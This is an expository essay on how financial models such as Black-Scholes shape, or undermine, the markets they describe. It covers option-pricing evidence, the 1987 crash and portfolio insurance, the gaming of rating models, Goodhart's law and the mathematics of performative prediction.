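A few limits on option prices hold whatever the volatility. Suppose a share that pays no dividends stands at $112, the interest rate is 5%, and a three-month call with a strike price of $100 costs $12.50. A trader can sell the share short, buy the call, and deposit $98.76, which will grow to $100 by the time the call expires. That is enough to buy the share back through the call, so the trader keeps at least 74 cents at no risk. The same trade makes a riskless profit whenever the call costs less than $13.24. *Empirical tests of boundary conditions for CBOE options* (1978) found that Chicago prices sometimes broke a limit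 of this kind. Trading on these violations would have made money on average, but the average profit would have been small compared with how widely the results varied.

Prices like these are wrong by any sensible formula. Part of the poor fit in the early years was therefore probably due to the market being new, and would have shrunk as traders gained experience, even if nobody had known the Black-Scholes formula.

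Mixon's *Option markets and implied volatility* (2009) compares options on American shares in 1873–75 with options in 2001–04. The older prices come from a financial weekly, in which brokers gave indicative terms for one-month options, then called "privileges", on about a dozen shares. A standard contract on 100 shares cost a fixed $106.25, including commission, and the buyer and seller bargained over the strike price instead. The implied volatility can still be found by running the formula backwards from the strike price, the fixed cost and the share price.

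The nineteenth-century options were very expensive. Mixon estimates that a one-month option on a share with an actual volatility of 30% would have had an implied volatility of 54% in the 1870s, compared with 36% in the later period. More cautious assumptions lower the 1870s estimate to 45%, still well above the actual volatility.

To find out when the markup shrank, he tracked McDonald's calls from 1971 to 1990. McDonald's was one of the 16 companies whose options the Chicago exchange offered when it opened. Before the opening, the volatility implied by the calls exceeded the share's recent volatility by an average of 16.2 percentage points, and afterwards by an average of 1.2 points. For the three-month call from the previous section, on a $100 share with a volatility of 20%, a gap of 16.2 points would mean a price of about $7.80, and a gap of 1.2 points a price of about $4.85.

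The gap closed almost as soon as the exchange opened. Mixon also checked the dates of some later events, including an advertisement for a Texas Instruments calculator that could work out Black-Scholes prices and a relaxation of the borrowing rules for market makers. He found some sign of a further fall after the rules changed. But the share price had just stopped falling after losing over 40% in a year, so he thinks the timing might be a coincidence.

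This casts doubt on the claim that the formula brought prices down. The exchange opened before Black and Scholes's main paper appeared in print, and traders didn't get programmable calculators until the mid-1970s. Mixon reasons that a fall in prices before the opening would have pointed to the spread of the model, and he found none. He still concludes that Barnesian performativity occurred, because prices dropped sharply towards the formula's values once the exchange opened. But he hasn't shown that people caused the drop by using the formula. A few firms, including Gladstein's, had model prices from the first days, and perhaps they sold enough options to lower prices, but we can't tell from the McDonald's data whether they did.

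The data are also limited to one company, and the prices from before April 1973 come from newspaper advertisements. Dealers presumably advertised the prices at which they hoped to sell, so some of the 16 points may be their profit margin. The result is also somewhat hard to reconcile with Gladstein's memory. In the worked example, a price 35% above the formula's corresponds to a gap of about 8 points of volatility. Either the high prices that alarmed him lasted only a short time, or he was using a low estimate of volatility, or McDonald's was unusual.

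### Two years of Chicago trades

Most of the evidence for a close fit in shape comes from Mark Rubinstein, the economist who had found Black's prices on the screen in San Francisco. His 1981 paper, *Nonparametric Tests of Alternative Option Pricing Models*, used all reported trades and quotes for the 30 most active option classes in Chicago from 23 August 1976 to 31 August 1978. A class is all the calls, or all the puts, on a single share.

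He used the exchange's own electronic records rather than closing prices, because an option's last trade of the day may come well before the share's. If the share price moves in between, an option that was correctly priced when it traded will look mispriced.

Even with these records, the market price was not always obvious. MacKenzie repeats an example from Rubinstein in which ten contracts of the same call traded while Polaroid shares stayed at $37.50. One sold for $3.25, eight for $3.375 and one for $3.50. Rubinstein used weighted averages, which here gives $3.375. If that call had three months left, the 25-cent range would cover more than three percentage points of implied volatility. It would be unreasonable to expect the Black-Scholes formula to match every trade, since no formula could have.

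Rubinstein also threw out every record from the first and last 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) of the trading day, so strictly his results describe prices in the middle of the day. Early trades often came from orders left over from the day before, and late ones could reflect market makers' attempts to influence the deposits they would have to keep. MacKenzie considers the exclusion sensible, since Rubinstein had been a trader and knew how people behaved on the floor. But MacKenzie also points out that it removes some of the busiest trading and builds in a view of what a normal market looks like.

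The test doesn't require knowing a share's true volatility, which nobody can observe, because it only compares options on the same share with each other. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 pairs, each with a lower and a higher strike price. If implied volatilities differ only because of noise, the lower-strike option should have the higher implied volatility in about 500 pairs. If it does in 700, the formula has a bias. The researcher can conclude this without knowing how the errors are distributed.

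The formula failed this kind of test. Calls that were close to expiry and had strike prices above the share price were expensive relative to other calls, and there were also biases across strike prices generally. In Mixon's summary, the slope of implied volatility across strike prices tended to be the same for different shares at any one time, but its direction changed over time. Random errors would not line up across companies like this, so something common to the whole market was moving prices away from the flat line the formula predicts.

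MacKenzie nevertheless describes the fit in these years as good "by social-science standards". This is compatible with the evidence of bias, because a large enough sample can make a researcher nearly certain of a bias that is too small for a trader to profit from after costs. Prices in 1976–78 did not match the formula exactly, but they seem to have been close to it.

Spreading should have produced this fit, but one would also expect it from a correct formula in a competitive market. The data begin in August 1976, too late to show prices converging. To measure how much the shape improved after 1973, someone would need to run the same test on trades from the exchange's first three years.

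### 19 October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones industrial average fell 22.6% and the S&P 500 fell about 20%. S&P 500 futures normally track the index closely, but they fell 29%.

The Black-Scholes formula assumes that share prices follow a log-normal model, under which a one-day fall of 29% is essentially impossible. If annual volatility is 20% and there are about 250 trading days in a year, the standard deviation of a day's return is 20% divided by the square root of 250, or about 1.26%. A 29% fall changes the logarithm of the price by −0.342, which is about 27 standard deviations. In *Recovering Probability Distributions from Option Prices* (1996), Jens Jackwerth and Mark Rubinstein put the probability at about 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

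Even if volatility had been 40% by then, rather than 20%, the fall would still have been more than 13 standard deviations, with a probability of about 10⁻⁴¹ under the model.

The crash also violated an assumption used to derive the formula, that traders can adjust their hedges continuously. Suppose an index stands at 100 and a trader sells a three-month put with a strike price of $85. With 20% volatility and 5% interest, the formula prices this put at 15 cents, and the hedge is to sell short about 0.036 units of the index. If the index then drops to 71 with no chance to trade on the way down, the trader owes at least $14 on the put and makes about $1 on the hedge, a loss of almost 90 times the price of the put.

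By Tuesday lunchtime, according to MacKenzie, the New York Stock Exchange was close to shutting because trading in even some of the largest companies could not start or continue. It was also uncertain whether people would pay what they owed. The clearing house of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the S&P futures traded, normally handled payments of about $120 million a day. On Monday night, the losers on those futures alone owed about twenty times that. The bank acting for the exchange was still $400 million short on Tuesday morning, and agreed to cover the shortfall three minutes before trading was due to begin. A trader using the Black-Scholes model would have had no reason to charge for these risks.

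### The skew

After the 1987 crash, the volatilities implied by option prices in the United States were no longer even roughly the same across strike prices. In index options, contracts that pay out after a large fall now implied much higher volatilities than the rest, a pattern called the volatility skew. MacKenzie is otherwise cautious about how much econometric tests can establish, but he lists the skew's existence after 1987 among the points on which econometricians seem to agree.

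A skew of a few percentage points has a large effect on prices. The table gives made-up implied volatilities for three-month options on an index at 100, again with interest at 5%.

| Option | Price if implied volatility is 20% | Implied volatility with a skew | Price with a skew |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Put, strike $85 | $0.15 | 30% | $0.82 |
| Call, strike $100 | $4.61 | 20% | $4.61 |
| Call, strike $115 | $0.51 | 16% | $0.20 |

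The price of the middle option hasn't changed, but protection against a fall of more than 15% now costs over five times as much. Traders still quote these prices as implied volatilities and use the formula to convert between the two, but they no longer believe that one volatility applies to every strike price.

There are at least two explanations for why the skew has lasted. Investors may have learned that markets can crash, in which case the skew reflects a more realistic view of how share prices move. Or there may be too few option sellers. Mixon cites work by David Bates, who argues that relatively few institutions write options and that limits on how much risk they can take push prices away from what standard models predict. In that case, crash protection could stay expensive even if everyone knew the exact probability of a crash.

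Skews also appeared in British and Japanese index options, but later than in the United States and in weaker form, even though shares in both countries also fell heavily in October 1987. If traders everywhere had learned the same correct lesson about risk from the crash, option prices should have changed at about the same time. The difference suggests that the skew depended partly on local experience and on who was selling options in each market. This evidence is suggestive at best, because American futures had fallen further in one day and the markets differed in many other ways.

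### Did the exchange do it?

Mixon credits the growth of option trading mostly to the exchange and gives the formula "a key supporting role". If he is right, people used the formula, but their use of it mattered less than MacKenzie thinks.

His explanation of the fall in prices is quite convincing. In the 1870s, wealthy men such as Russell Sage wrote options and sold them through brokers to small speculators. The speculators had to pay in advance and could not write options themselves, because nobody knew whether they could pay what they might owe. With so few sellers, those who did sell could charge a lot for taking the risk. A modern exchange lets many more people sell, so the price of taking that risk falls. He considers whether the old options were expensive just because they were hard to resell, but cites research in which options that were hard to trade sold for less.

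This could explain the level of prices without the formula, but not the shape. Although more sellers would make options cheaper, there is no obvious reason why this alone would lead calls with strike prices of $100 and $105 to imply the same volatility. Sellers need some idea of what one option should cost relative to another, and Black's sheets gave them one. So the exchange may have had more influence on the level, and the formula more on the shape. This is compatible with *Constructing a market, performing theory*, which also credits changes in market conditions.

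A better test of the level would compare options that were on the exchange with those that were not. The exchange started with options on only 16 companies, and dealers went on selling options on others in the old way. If the formula was driving prices down, these options should have become cheaper too, since dealers could read the same journal articles. If only the options on the exchange became cheaper, the exchange is the better explanation. Mixon's method of collecting old newspaper advertisements would work for this test.

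### Did traders already know how?

Alternatively, traders may have worked out how to price and hedge options long before 1973, and the formula may only have put their methods into mathematical form. This would challenge the claim that using the formula mattered, and perhaps even the claim that traders relied on it at all.

There is good evidence that some of the knowledge was old. Mixon found that a journalist in 1846 described buying a call and selling half the corresponding shares, a trade that makes money if the share price moves sharply either way. In 1902 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that London dealers who sold a call immediately bought half the shares, because long experience had taught them that this was profitable. New York dealers usually did not. In the same year a writer named Higgins proposed pricing options by starting with a share's typical monthly fluctuation and adding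 a cushion for interest, the risk of default and a fair profit, but acknowledged that traders did not really work this way.

Buying half the shares is a decent approximation to delta hedging when the strike price is near the share price. For the $100 call in the previous section, the model's delta is 0.57, so a seller who holds half a share loses only about 7 cents when the share rises by $1. But the rule prescribes half a share for every option. The $105 call has a delta of 0.38, so half a share is too much, and the error grows for strike prices further from the share price. The rule also doesn't give a price for the call, so although it would have helped a London dealer to survive, a Chicago trader could not have used it to tell whether one call was cheap relative to another.

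Mixon's bigger claim is that pricing behaviour in the 1870s was fundamentally the same as in 2001–04. He tested for seven patterns and found all of them in both periods. For instance, implied volatility usually exceeded actual volatility and was higher for shares that moved more. Both periods also had a volatility skew, and when the average skew steepened, the skew on individual shares steepened by about the same amount on average.

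The old quotes covered only a few strike prices, so he had to interpolate. He tested the interpolation by discarding most of his modern data, interpolating from the rest, and comparing the result with the full data. The method overstated implied volatility by an average of 0.6 percentage points, too little to change his conclusions.

But both his samples fall outside the years in which the formula is supposed to have shaped prices. If traders priced options with a skew before the formula, nearly without one from 1976 to 1987, and with one again afterwards, comparing 1873–75 with 2001–04 would miss the change. His McDonald's series does cover the middle years, but only for the level of prices, not the skew. The skew of the 1870s could be the paper's most useful evidence for MacKenzie, because it suggests that traders don't arrive at a flat line on their own.

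This supports only a tentative conclusion. The old sample is short, includes the financial crisis of 1873, and comes from options on single companies, whereas the post-1987 skew is best known from options on indices. Implied volatilities at several strike prices from the 1950s and 1960s would help, because dealers were then selling options without the formula and no recent panic was distorting prices. Firms' own records of what they calculated and how they hedged would help test the claim that Chicago traders never relied on the formula. Existing evidence about Black's subscribers and O'Connor and Associates shows that some traders did rely on it, but not how many.

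### Did traders slowly learn the right price?

MacKenzie points out that the fit broke down in 1987 and did not come back. He uses this to argue against the suggestion that the formula was simply correct and traders took a few years to learn it. If the formula had been the right way to price options, prices should have kept fitting it once traders had learned it.

The reply is effective against anyone who thinks the formula is right for all times and places. It is less effective against a defender of efficient markets who says that traders used the best information they had, both when they adopted the formula and when they modified it after the crash. The breakdown in 1987 does not show what caused the good fit in 1976.

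But if the skew is a sensible response to the risk of a crash, the nearly flat line before 1987 was a mistake, because that risk existed then too. Anyone who holds this second version therefore has to explain why so many experienced traders, with their own money at stake, erred in the same direction. An obvious possibility is that many of them used a formula that ignores crashes.

This also exposes a gap in MacKenzie's argument about the halved and doubled formulas. Those errors would have shown up quickly in traders' losses, but an error about rare events could take years to show up. Suppose that a crash like that of 1987 comes once every 20 years and costs the seller of the put in the table, which the formula prices at 15 cents, $14. Spread over 80 quarters, that adds 17.5 cents a quarter to the seller's average loss, so the seller should charge more than twice the formula's price to break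 even on average. Yet someone who sold these puts at the formula's price from 1973 would probably have made steady profits for 14 years, and would have had good reason to think the formula was excellent. Using it could therefore have kept prices wrong for a long time, even if the error was large.

The main alternative explanation is complacency. Wall Street had not seen a crash like 1987's since 1929, and traders might have undercharged for crash protection even without a formula. Prices from the 1950s and 1960s would help test this too. If protection was already cheap then, complacency is enough to explain the low prices. If it became cheap only once the formula came into use, while the memory of 1929 was fading no faster than before, that would be much better evidence of performativity than the Chicago data alone. Comparing exchanges where traders adopted the formula at different dates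 would also help, because a general change in mood shouldn't follow the dates of adoption.

### Brisset: the shares never fitted

Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, disputes that the market ever came to resemble the model. The model derives option prices from a description of how share prices move. Brisset argues that a flat line shows only that traders priced options in agreement with the model. He says share prices themselves never moved as the model described, takes the crash of 1987 as proof, and concludes that the model never became self-fulfilling.

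His factual claims about shares are well supported. In the 1960s the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had already proposed that price changes have "fat tails", meaning that extreme movements are far more common than under a bell curve. As MacKenzie describes, Mandelbrot's version made the standard deviation of price changes infinite. Eugene Fama was enthusiastic for a time, but others objected fiercely because it would have made most of their statistical methods useless. Finance theorists kept the log-normal model, in which volatility is finite and a single number can describe it. Brisset's "never" suggests that this model was always a bad approximation. One day's crash can't prove that, but it is more than enough to reject the version with constant volatility of around 20%.

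Brisset's objection doesn't defeat MacKenzie's claim about option prices, because MacKenzie's definition requires only movement towards the model's description and can apply to one part of that description at a time. Option prices seem to have moved towards it, at least in shape. Trading costs did too, though mostly for reasons unrelated to the formula. Stock prices did not come to follow a random walk with constant volatility, but MacKenzie's claim doesn't require that. The objection does rule out the stronger claim that finance theory made the stock market behave as the theory described.

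The distinction matters because the price an option seller receives depends on other traders' opinions, while the amount the seller later has to pay out depends on how the share price moves. From 1976 to 1987, agreement among traders could make the formula look accurate every day without making it any safer to rely on.

Researchers could also test whether use of the model changed how share prices moved. They could compare a share's daily movements before and after options on it began trading, using similar shares without options as a control, and check whether large jumps became rarer or more common. There is some reason to expect that use of the model made share prices fit it less well. A trader who has sold calls and is delta hedging has to buy shares as the price rises and sell them as it falls. If enough traders do this at once, they will make the share's movements larger.

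## How using a model can make it less accurate

If delta hedging makes share prices swing more widely than the Black-Scholes model assumes, then using the model makes it less accurate, an example of counterperformativity.

Models fail much more often for reasons unrelated to their use than because of it. Markets seldom behave exactly as any model describes, and even a severe failure can have nothing to do with the model's users. If a war breaks out and share prices halve in a day, the log-normal model has failed, but using it didn't cause the fall. In *Counterperformativity* (2018), MacKenzie and Bamford reserve the term for cases in which using a model undermines what the model assumes.

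### Portfolio insurance

Suppose a pension fund owns $100 million of shares and wants to limit its losses over the next three months to about 5%. It could buy puts with a strike price 5% below the current level. With 20% volatility and 5% interest, the Black-Scholes formula prices these at about $1.5 million, and the fund would have to pay a similar amount every quarter to stay protected.

In 1976 Hayne Leland, a financial economist at Berkeley, realised that a fund could get roughly the same protection without buying the put, by maintaining the put's replicating portfolio of shares and cash. He helped set up a firm that sold this service as "portfolio insurance". The firm and its competitors signed up more and more institutions during the share boom of the 1980s.

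Portfolio insurers mostly traded S&P 500 futures, because selling futures offsets the risk of holding shares. For the three-month put in this example, the model gives the following hedges at the start of the period:

| Level of the index | Part of the portfolio to hedge |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | 25% |
| 95 | 43% |
| 90 | 64% |
| 85 | 83% |

The fund sells more futures as the index falls and buys them back as it rises, so it loses money whenever the market changes direction. If the index drops from 100 to 95 and quickly recovers, the fund has sold futures on 18% of its portfolio at 95 and bought them back at 100, losing about $0.9 million. The fund takes these losses instead of paying for the put. In stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a member of a task force that investigated the crash explains that the method was cheaper than buying puts only if the market moved less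 than put prices implied.

The table doesn't account for how the fund's own selling affects the index, because the model assumes that investors can trade without moving prices. That assumption is accurate enough for one fund, but not for hundreds of funds that all have to sell on the same afternoon.

When the index is between 100 and 90, the rule requires a fund to sell futures on about 4% of its portfolio for every one-point fall. Suppose bad news lowers the index by 3 points, and every $10 billion of selling lowers it by a further 2 points (an invented figure). If funds with $60 billion of shares follow the rule, each one-point fall makes them sell $2.4 billion, which lowers the index by another 0.48 points. That fall causes more selling, which lowers it by another 0.23 points, and so on. Each point of the original fall therefore grows to 1 + 0.48 + 0.48² + … = 1/(1 − 0.48), or about 1.9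 points, and the 3-point fall becomes about 5.8 points.

| Shares covered by the rule | Further fall caused by each one-point fall | Total fall after 3 points of bad news |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $1 billion | 0.008 points | 3.0 points |
| $30 billion | 0.24 points | 3.9 points |
| $60 billion | 0.48 points | 5.8 points |
| $90 billion | 0.72 points | 10.7 points |

The fall in share prices grows much faster than the amount of money managed with the rule. Going from $1 billion to $30 billion adds less than a point to the fall, but going from $60 billion to $90 billion adds almost five. At $125 billion, each round of selling would be as large as the one before, and the fall would stop only when other investors decided that shares were cheap enough to buy. A fund could not have found this by testing the rule on old prices, because hardly anyone was using it when those prices formed.

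Traders call this a gamma trap. Gamma is the rate at which an option's delta changes as the share price moves, so it determines how much a hedger has to trade after each move. MacKenzie and Bamford think that gamma traps are fairly common and that few people hear of them because journalists are reluctant to explain gamma.

### How much of the crash was portfolio insurance?

According to Leland, his firm's futures trader told his bosses on 19 October 1987 that prices would "go to zero" if he tried to make all the sales the method required. The task force member recalls that funds were using the method to hedge between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares.

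The American futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), found that portfolio hedgers sold about 15,000 to 34,000 S&P 500 futures contracts a day, or 10 to 30% of all trading in them. That is a lot for one strategy, though others accounted for most of the trading. The percentage probably understates the pressure on prices, because total volume also includes contracts that traders bought and sold again minutes later.

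The selling could have reached the share market through index arbitrage. When futures fall below the index, arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell the shares, which pushes share prices down and leads the insurers to sell again. The CFTC reasoned that this loop should have been strongest on 16 and 19 October, when both groups were active. But its data on trading within each day did not support the claim that the two strategies had combined to cause the large falls. In every half hour after 10 a.m. on 19 October, other computer-assisted selling programs that did not involve futures sold more shares than index arbitrage did.

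This is decent evidence against the loop, but portfolio insurance may still have made the crash worse. Investors who saw futures prices collapsing could decide to sell their shares, or not to buy any, without an arbitrageur being involved. The presidential task force on the crash, led by Nicholas Brady, concluded that portfolio insurance had made it more severe "both directly and indirectly", in the words of the Los Angeles Times (1988). The indirect part presumably includes the effect on other traders, since the task force said that selling by portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds encouraged some aggressive institutions to sell too. *Financial Markets* (1988), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the GAO, attributed the crash to a mixture of economic, political, psychological and trading causes.

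MacKenzie concluded that it "seems impossible to determine" how much portfolio insurance contributed to the 1987 crash, and this seems right. Trading records can show who sold, but not what buyers would have done if the portfolio insurers had not sold.

Even if portfolio insurance caused half of the S&P 500's 20% fall, a one-day fall of 10% would still have been more than eight standard deviations at 20% volatility, so the log-normal model would have failed anyway. Portfolio insurers may have made the misfit far worse, but they were probably not the only reason for it. Their effect on the volatility skew is even harder to judge, because nobody knows whether a 10% fall would have frightened option traders into changing their prices permanently.

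### Gaming the model

MacKenzie and Bamford list the gamma trap as one of three ways that using a model can undermine it, and don't claim the list is complete. Another is gaming, in which people look for ways around a model that a regulator or other gatekeeper relies on. Their example is the banking crisis of 2007–08.

Credit-rating agencies grade debts by how likely the borrowers are to repay, with AAA as the top grade. From the 1980s, banks increasingly packaged thousands of mortgages or other loans into single securities. These were too complicated to grade by experience alone, so the agencies turned to mathematical models. They published the details and let banks download the models as software. A bank could then keep changing the mixture of loans until it found the one that paid the most interest and still got the grade it needed. MacKenzie and Bamford mention two unnamed people who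 had helped build systems that automated this search.

Suppose a model gives two mortgages the same 1% chance of default, but one pays 6% interest and the other 8%. The lender probably charged more on the second because of a risk the model leaves out. A bank choosing loans for a security picks the second, since it pays more and doesn't lower the security's grade. After thousands of such choices, the security contains mostly loans for which the model is too optimistic, even if the model was about right for mortgages in general. Demand for these loans also encouraged lenders to make more of them, so the quality of new mortgages fell while the grades barely changed.

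In 2006 the rating agency Standard & Poor's had a model with assumed default rates for securities made from subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit). The actual rates were around a hundred times higher. MacKenzie and Bamford say the assumptions were perfectly defensible given experience up to then, and that gaming made them so wrong.

The size of the error doesn't show that gaming made the models less accurate. House prices fell across the United States, and a model fitted to years of rising prices would have done badly even if nobody had gamed it. A better test would compare mortgages that banks packaged using the agencies' software with similar mortgages that lenders kept. If gaming mattered, the packaged mortgages should have defaulted more often than the others that the models rated equally risky. The account of how banks chose the loans is still convincing, and it predicts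 that the models would underestimate risk, whereas bad luck could produce errors in either direction.

### Choosing a model in the hope that it will be wrong

In Chicago in 1999–2000, MacKenzie was surprised to find the Options Clearing Corporation using the kind of model that Mandelbrot had proposed in the 1960s and finance theorists had abandoned. The corporation stands between the buyer and seller of every option traded on an American exchange, so it loses money if either cannot pay. To protect itself, it collects deposits, called margin, and sets their size using a model of how far prices might move.

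A model that uses the bell curve can make a crisis worse. Suppose the corporation sets margin in proportion to the standard deviation of the last 60 daily price changes. If each change was about 1%, up or down, the standard deviation is about 1%. If the market then moves 20% in a day, it rises to about 2.8%, and traders who have just lost heavily must post almost three times as much margin. Some will have to sell assets to raise the money, which moves prices further.

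Mandelbrot's distributions have a parameter, alpha, that is greater than 0 and at most 2. At 2 the distribution is the bell curve, and lower values make extreme movements more likely. The corporation's statisticians settled on about 1.65. Such a model already allows for extreme days, so another one hardly changes its estimates, and margin stays fairly steady. The corporation thus adopted a model that assigns disasters a fairly high probability in order to make them less likely. MacKenzie and Bamford call this deliberate counterperformativity. It resembles Merton's suicidal prophecy, except that the people making the prophecy want it to fail.

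Their evidence concerns the corporation's reasons for the change and comes partly from an interview with someone who worked there. It doesn't show that the change prevented any disasters. The protection also comes from keeping margin steady, which the corporation could have done with a simple fixed rule and no theory about price changes.

### Published anomalies

Traders who exploit an anomaly make the finding that revealed it less accurate, even though they may make the efficient-market hypothesis more accurate. Suppose a researcher correctly reports that a certain type of share returns 10% a year on average when equally risky shares return 6%. A share of this type costs $100 now and will be worth $110 on average in a year. Readers who believe the finding buy the shares, and once they have pushed the price up to about $103.77, the expected return is down to 6% and the finding is no longer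 true.

A shrinking anomaly is not enough to show that trading on it made it shrink, because some anomalies were never real. A researcher who tries hundreds of trading rules on the same data will find a few that worked by chance, and these will stop working whether or not anyone trades on them.

The timing of the decline can help separate the two explanations. A researcher's data usually end some time before the paper comes out, so there is a period when the rule can be tested on new data but few people know about it. If the extra return disappears during that period, the finding was probably luck. If it lasts until publication and then shrinks, trading is the better explanation. The comparison is imperfect, because investors may hear about a finding before it is published, and falling trading costs could erode an anomaly at any time. A clear answer also requires many anomalies, because the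 returns on any one are very noisy.

### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its accuracy once people aim at it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, applies the idea to tests of AI systems and traces it to the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 writing on monetary policy. Suppose a central bank notices that inflation tends to follow growth in bank deposits, so it limits that growth to keep inflation down. Banks and their customers then have a reason to move money into accounts that don't count as deposits. Deposit growth stays within the limit, but people spend as much as before, so it no longer predicts inflation.

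Counterperformativity occurs when using a model makes its assumptions less true, which can happen without anyone trying to hit a target or make the model look good. Portfolio insurers traded to protect their clients' money, and those trades helped to falsify the assumption that their trading would not move prices.

Goodhart's law can also apply where no theory is involved. In 2015 American regulators learned that Volkswagen's engineers had written software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran until the test ended. This made the test results a poor guide to emissions on the road, but it didn't affect the accuracy of any theory of how engines work.

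Credit ratings before 2008 lost accuracy in both ways. Banks designed securities to get a particular grade, which made the grade less reliable. They did this by filling the securities with worse loans, which also made the default rates in the agencies' models less accurate. The two problems still need different remedies. Keeping the rating software secret would have made the grades harder to game, but it would not have helped with a gamma trap.

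### What decides the direction

Spreaders and portfolio insurers both used the Black-Scholes model, but they traded on different signals. Spreaders bought options that were cheap by the model's standards and sold those that were expensive, so their trades tended to move option prices toward the model's. Portfolio insurers sold because the index had fallen, whether or not it was already too low. Their sales also moved share prices, which the model takes as given, whereas spreading moved the option prices it is supposed to explain.

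Hedging with the model does not always destabilise share prices. An option buyer who hedges buys shares as they fall and sells them as they rise, while a seller who hedges does the opposite. If the buyer and seller of every option both hedged, their trades would cancel out. Portfolio insurers traded like option sellers, but they had created their puts themselves, so there were no buyers of those puts to hedge in the opposite direction. The effect on share prices therefore depends on who hedges and how much, which the formula does not determine.

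Even trades that correct deviations from a model can widen them when firms have to unwind their positions. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose partners included Scholes and Robert C. Merton, made large profits from price discrepancies in the 1990s, and other firms copied it. MacKenzie calls the resulting overlapping positions a "superportfolio". While firms were adding to it, their trades should have narrowed the discrepancies. On 17 August 1998, Russia defaulted on its rouble bonds. Firms that had lost money on those bonds had to sell other parts of the superportfolio, which moved prices against others holding the same positions and forced them to sell as well.

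## Theory and experiments on predictions that change what they predict

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, even if the forecaster tries to allow for people's reactions, because publishing a prediction can make it fail. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote without a published forecast, but some of her supporters stay at home when they expect an easy victory. She loses 0.4 percentage points for every point the forecast is above 50%. If the published forecast is 60%, she gets only 56%. If the forecaster publishes 56% instead, the candidate gets 57.6%, so that forecast is wrong too.

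A forecast of about 57.1% would come true, though, because it would lower her share by about 2.9 points, to 57.1%. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts, proved that such a forecast exists under fairly general conditions. The conditions are that the outcome stays within fixed limits, as a vote share does, and never jumps when the forecast changes slightly.

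To see why, imagine a graph with the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting vote up the side, both from 0 to 100%. A forecast comes true wherever the curve meets the diagonal line on which the two are equal. The curve can't be below the diagonal at a forecast of 0%, since nobody gets a negative share of the vote, or above it at 100%. A curve without jumps therefore has to meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, from topology, extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once.

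If the curve jumps, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose the candidate's supporters all become complacent at the same forecast level, so that she gets 60% if the forecast is 55% or lower and 50% if it is higher. Every possible forecast is then wrong. Votes come in whole numbers, so strictly speaking the result always moves in jumps, and critics have raised this as an objection to Simon's proof. In a large electorate these jumps hardly matter as long as people respond at different forecast levels, because each person changes the result by a tiny fraction.

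In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) modeled an economy whose traders face uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) also points out that proving a correct forecast exists doesn't show how to find it. A pollster who knew that each point of forecast support lowers the candidate's result by 0.4 points could calculate the correct forecast, but pollsters don't know numbers like that in advance.

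### Retraining on the results

People often retrain a model on newer data when it no longer fits. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens under retraining when the model itself causes the data to change. Its main example is a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default.

Suppose 10 out of every 100 borrowers would default if the bank charged everyone its lowest rate. The bank sets its rates according to its forecast, and each default it forecasts per 100 loans causes k additional defaults, so defaults average 10 + k × forecast. If k is 0.5, a forecast of 10 leads to 15 defaults. The bank retrains and forecasts 15, which leads to 17.5. With further retraining, the forecasts approach 20. A forecast of 20 is exactly right, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

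If the bank uses its forecasts to prevent defaults, for instance by offering help with repayments, k is negative. The table shows what happens for four values of k, given that defaults can't go below 0 or above 100.

| k | Successive forecasts | Forecast that would come true |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75, … | 20 |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25, … | 6.67 |
| 1.5 | 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25, 100, 100, … | 100 |
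| −1.5 | 10, 0, 10, 0, … | 4 |

When k is 1.5, the forecasts grow by more each time and stop only when there are no borrowers left to default. When k is −1.5, a forecast of 4 would come true, but the bank never finds it. It forecasts 10 and prevents every default, then concludes that there is no risk, stops helping, and gets 10 defaults again.

Once the bank in the first row has settled on 20, its forecasts are accurate every year, even though only 10 borrowers would have defaulted at the lowest rate. The bank couldn't discover this from further records, because finding k requires seeing what happens under different forecasts, and its forecasts have stopped changing. A good fit therefore can't show that a model only describes what it predicts. The bank could offer some randomly chosen borrowers the rates that go with a forecast of 16. If 18 in 100 of them defaulted, it would know that the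 forecasts were affecting the outcome. Rubinstein's option prices from 1976–78 have a similar weakness as evidence, since they begin after the formula came into use.

### The convergence condition

Perdomo and colleagues state this for predictive models in general. Write θ for the model's adjustable numbers, Z for a data point, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts that data point. The new ingredient is D(θ), the distribution of data that results when people act on the model with settings θ. In ordinary statistics the distribution is the same whichever model people use. Here, each model has its own, and they call its average loss on that distribution the performative risk:

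PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining would return the same model. Retraining means choosing the next θ to minimise the average loss on data from D(θₜ), where θₜ is the current model.

They proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

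ε < γ/β

The three constants are:

- ε, the sensitivity of the data to the model. If θ changes by one unit, the data shift by at most ε. The distance between two distributions is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other.
- γ, the strong convexity of the loss. It is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. A high γ means that the data pin down the best θ firmly.
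- β, the smoothness of the loss. The gradient of the loss, which tells the modeller which way to adjust θ, changes by at most β when θ or a data point changes by one unit.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks toward zero if this factor is below 1. If the bank measures its loss as squared error, β and γ are equal and ε is the absolute value of k, so the condition holds when k is between −1 and 1. With k = 0.5, the forecast's distance from 20 halves each round, from 10 to 5 to 2.5.

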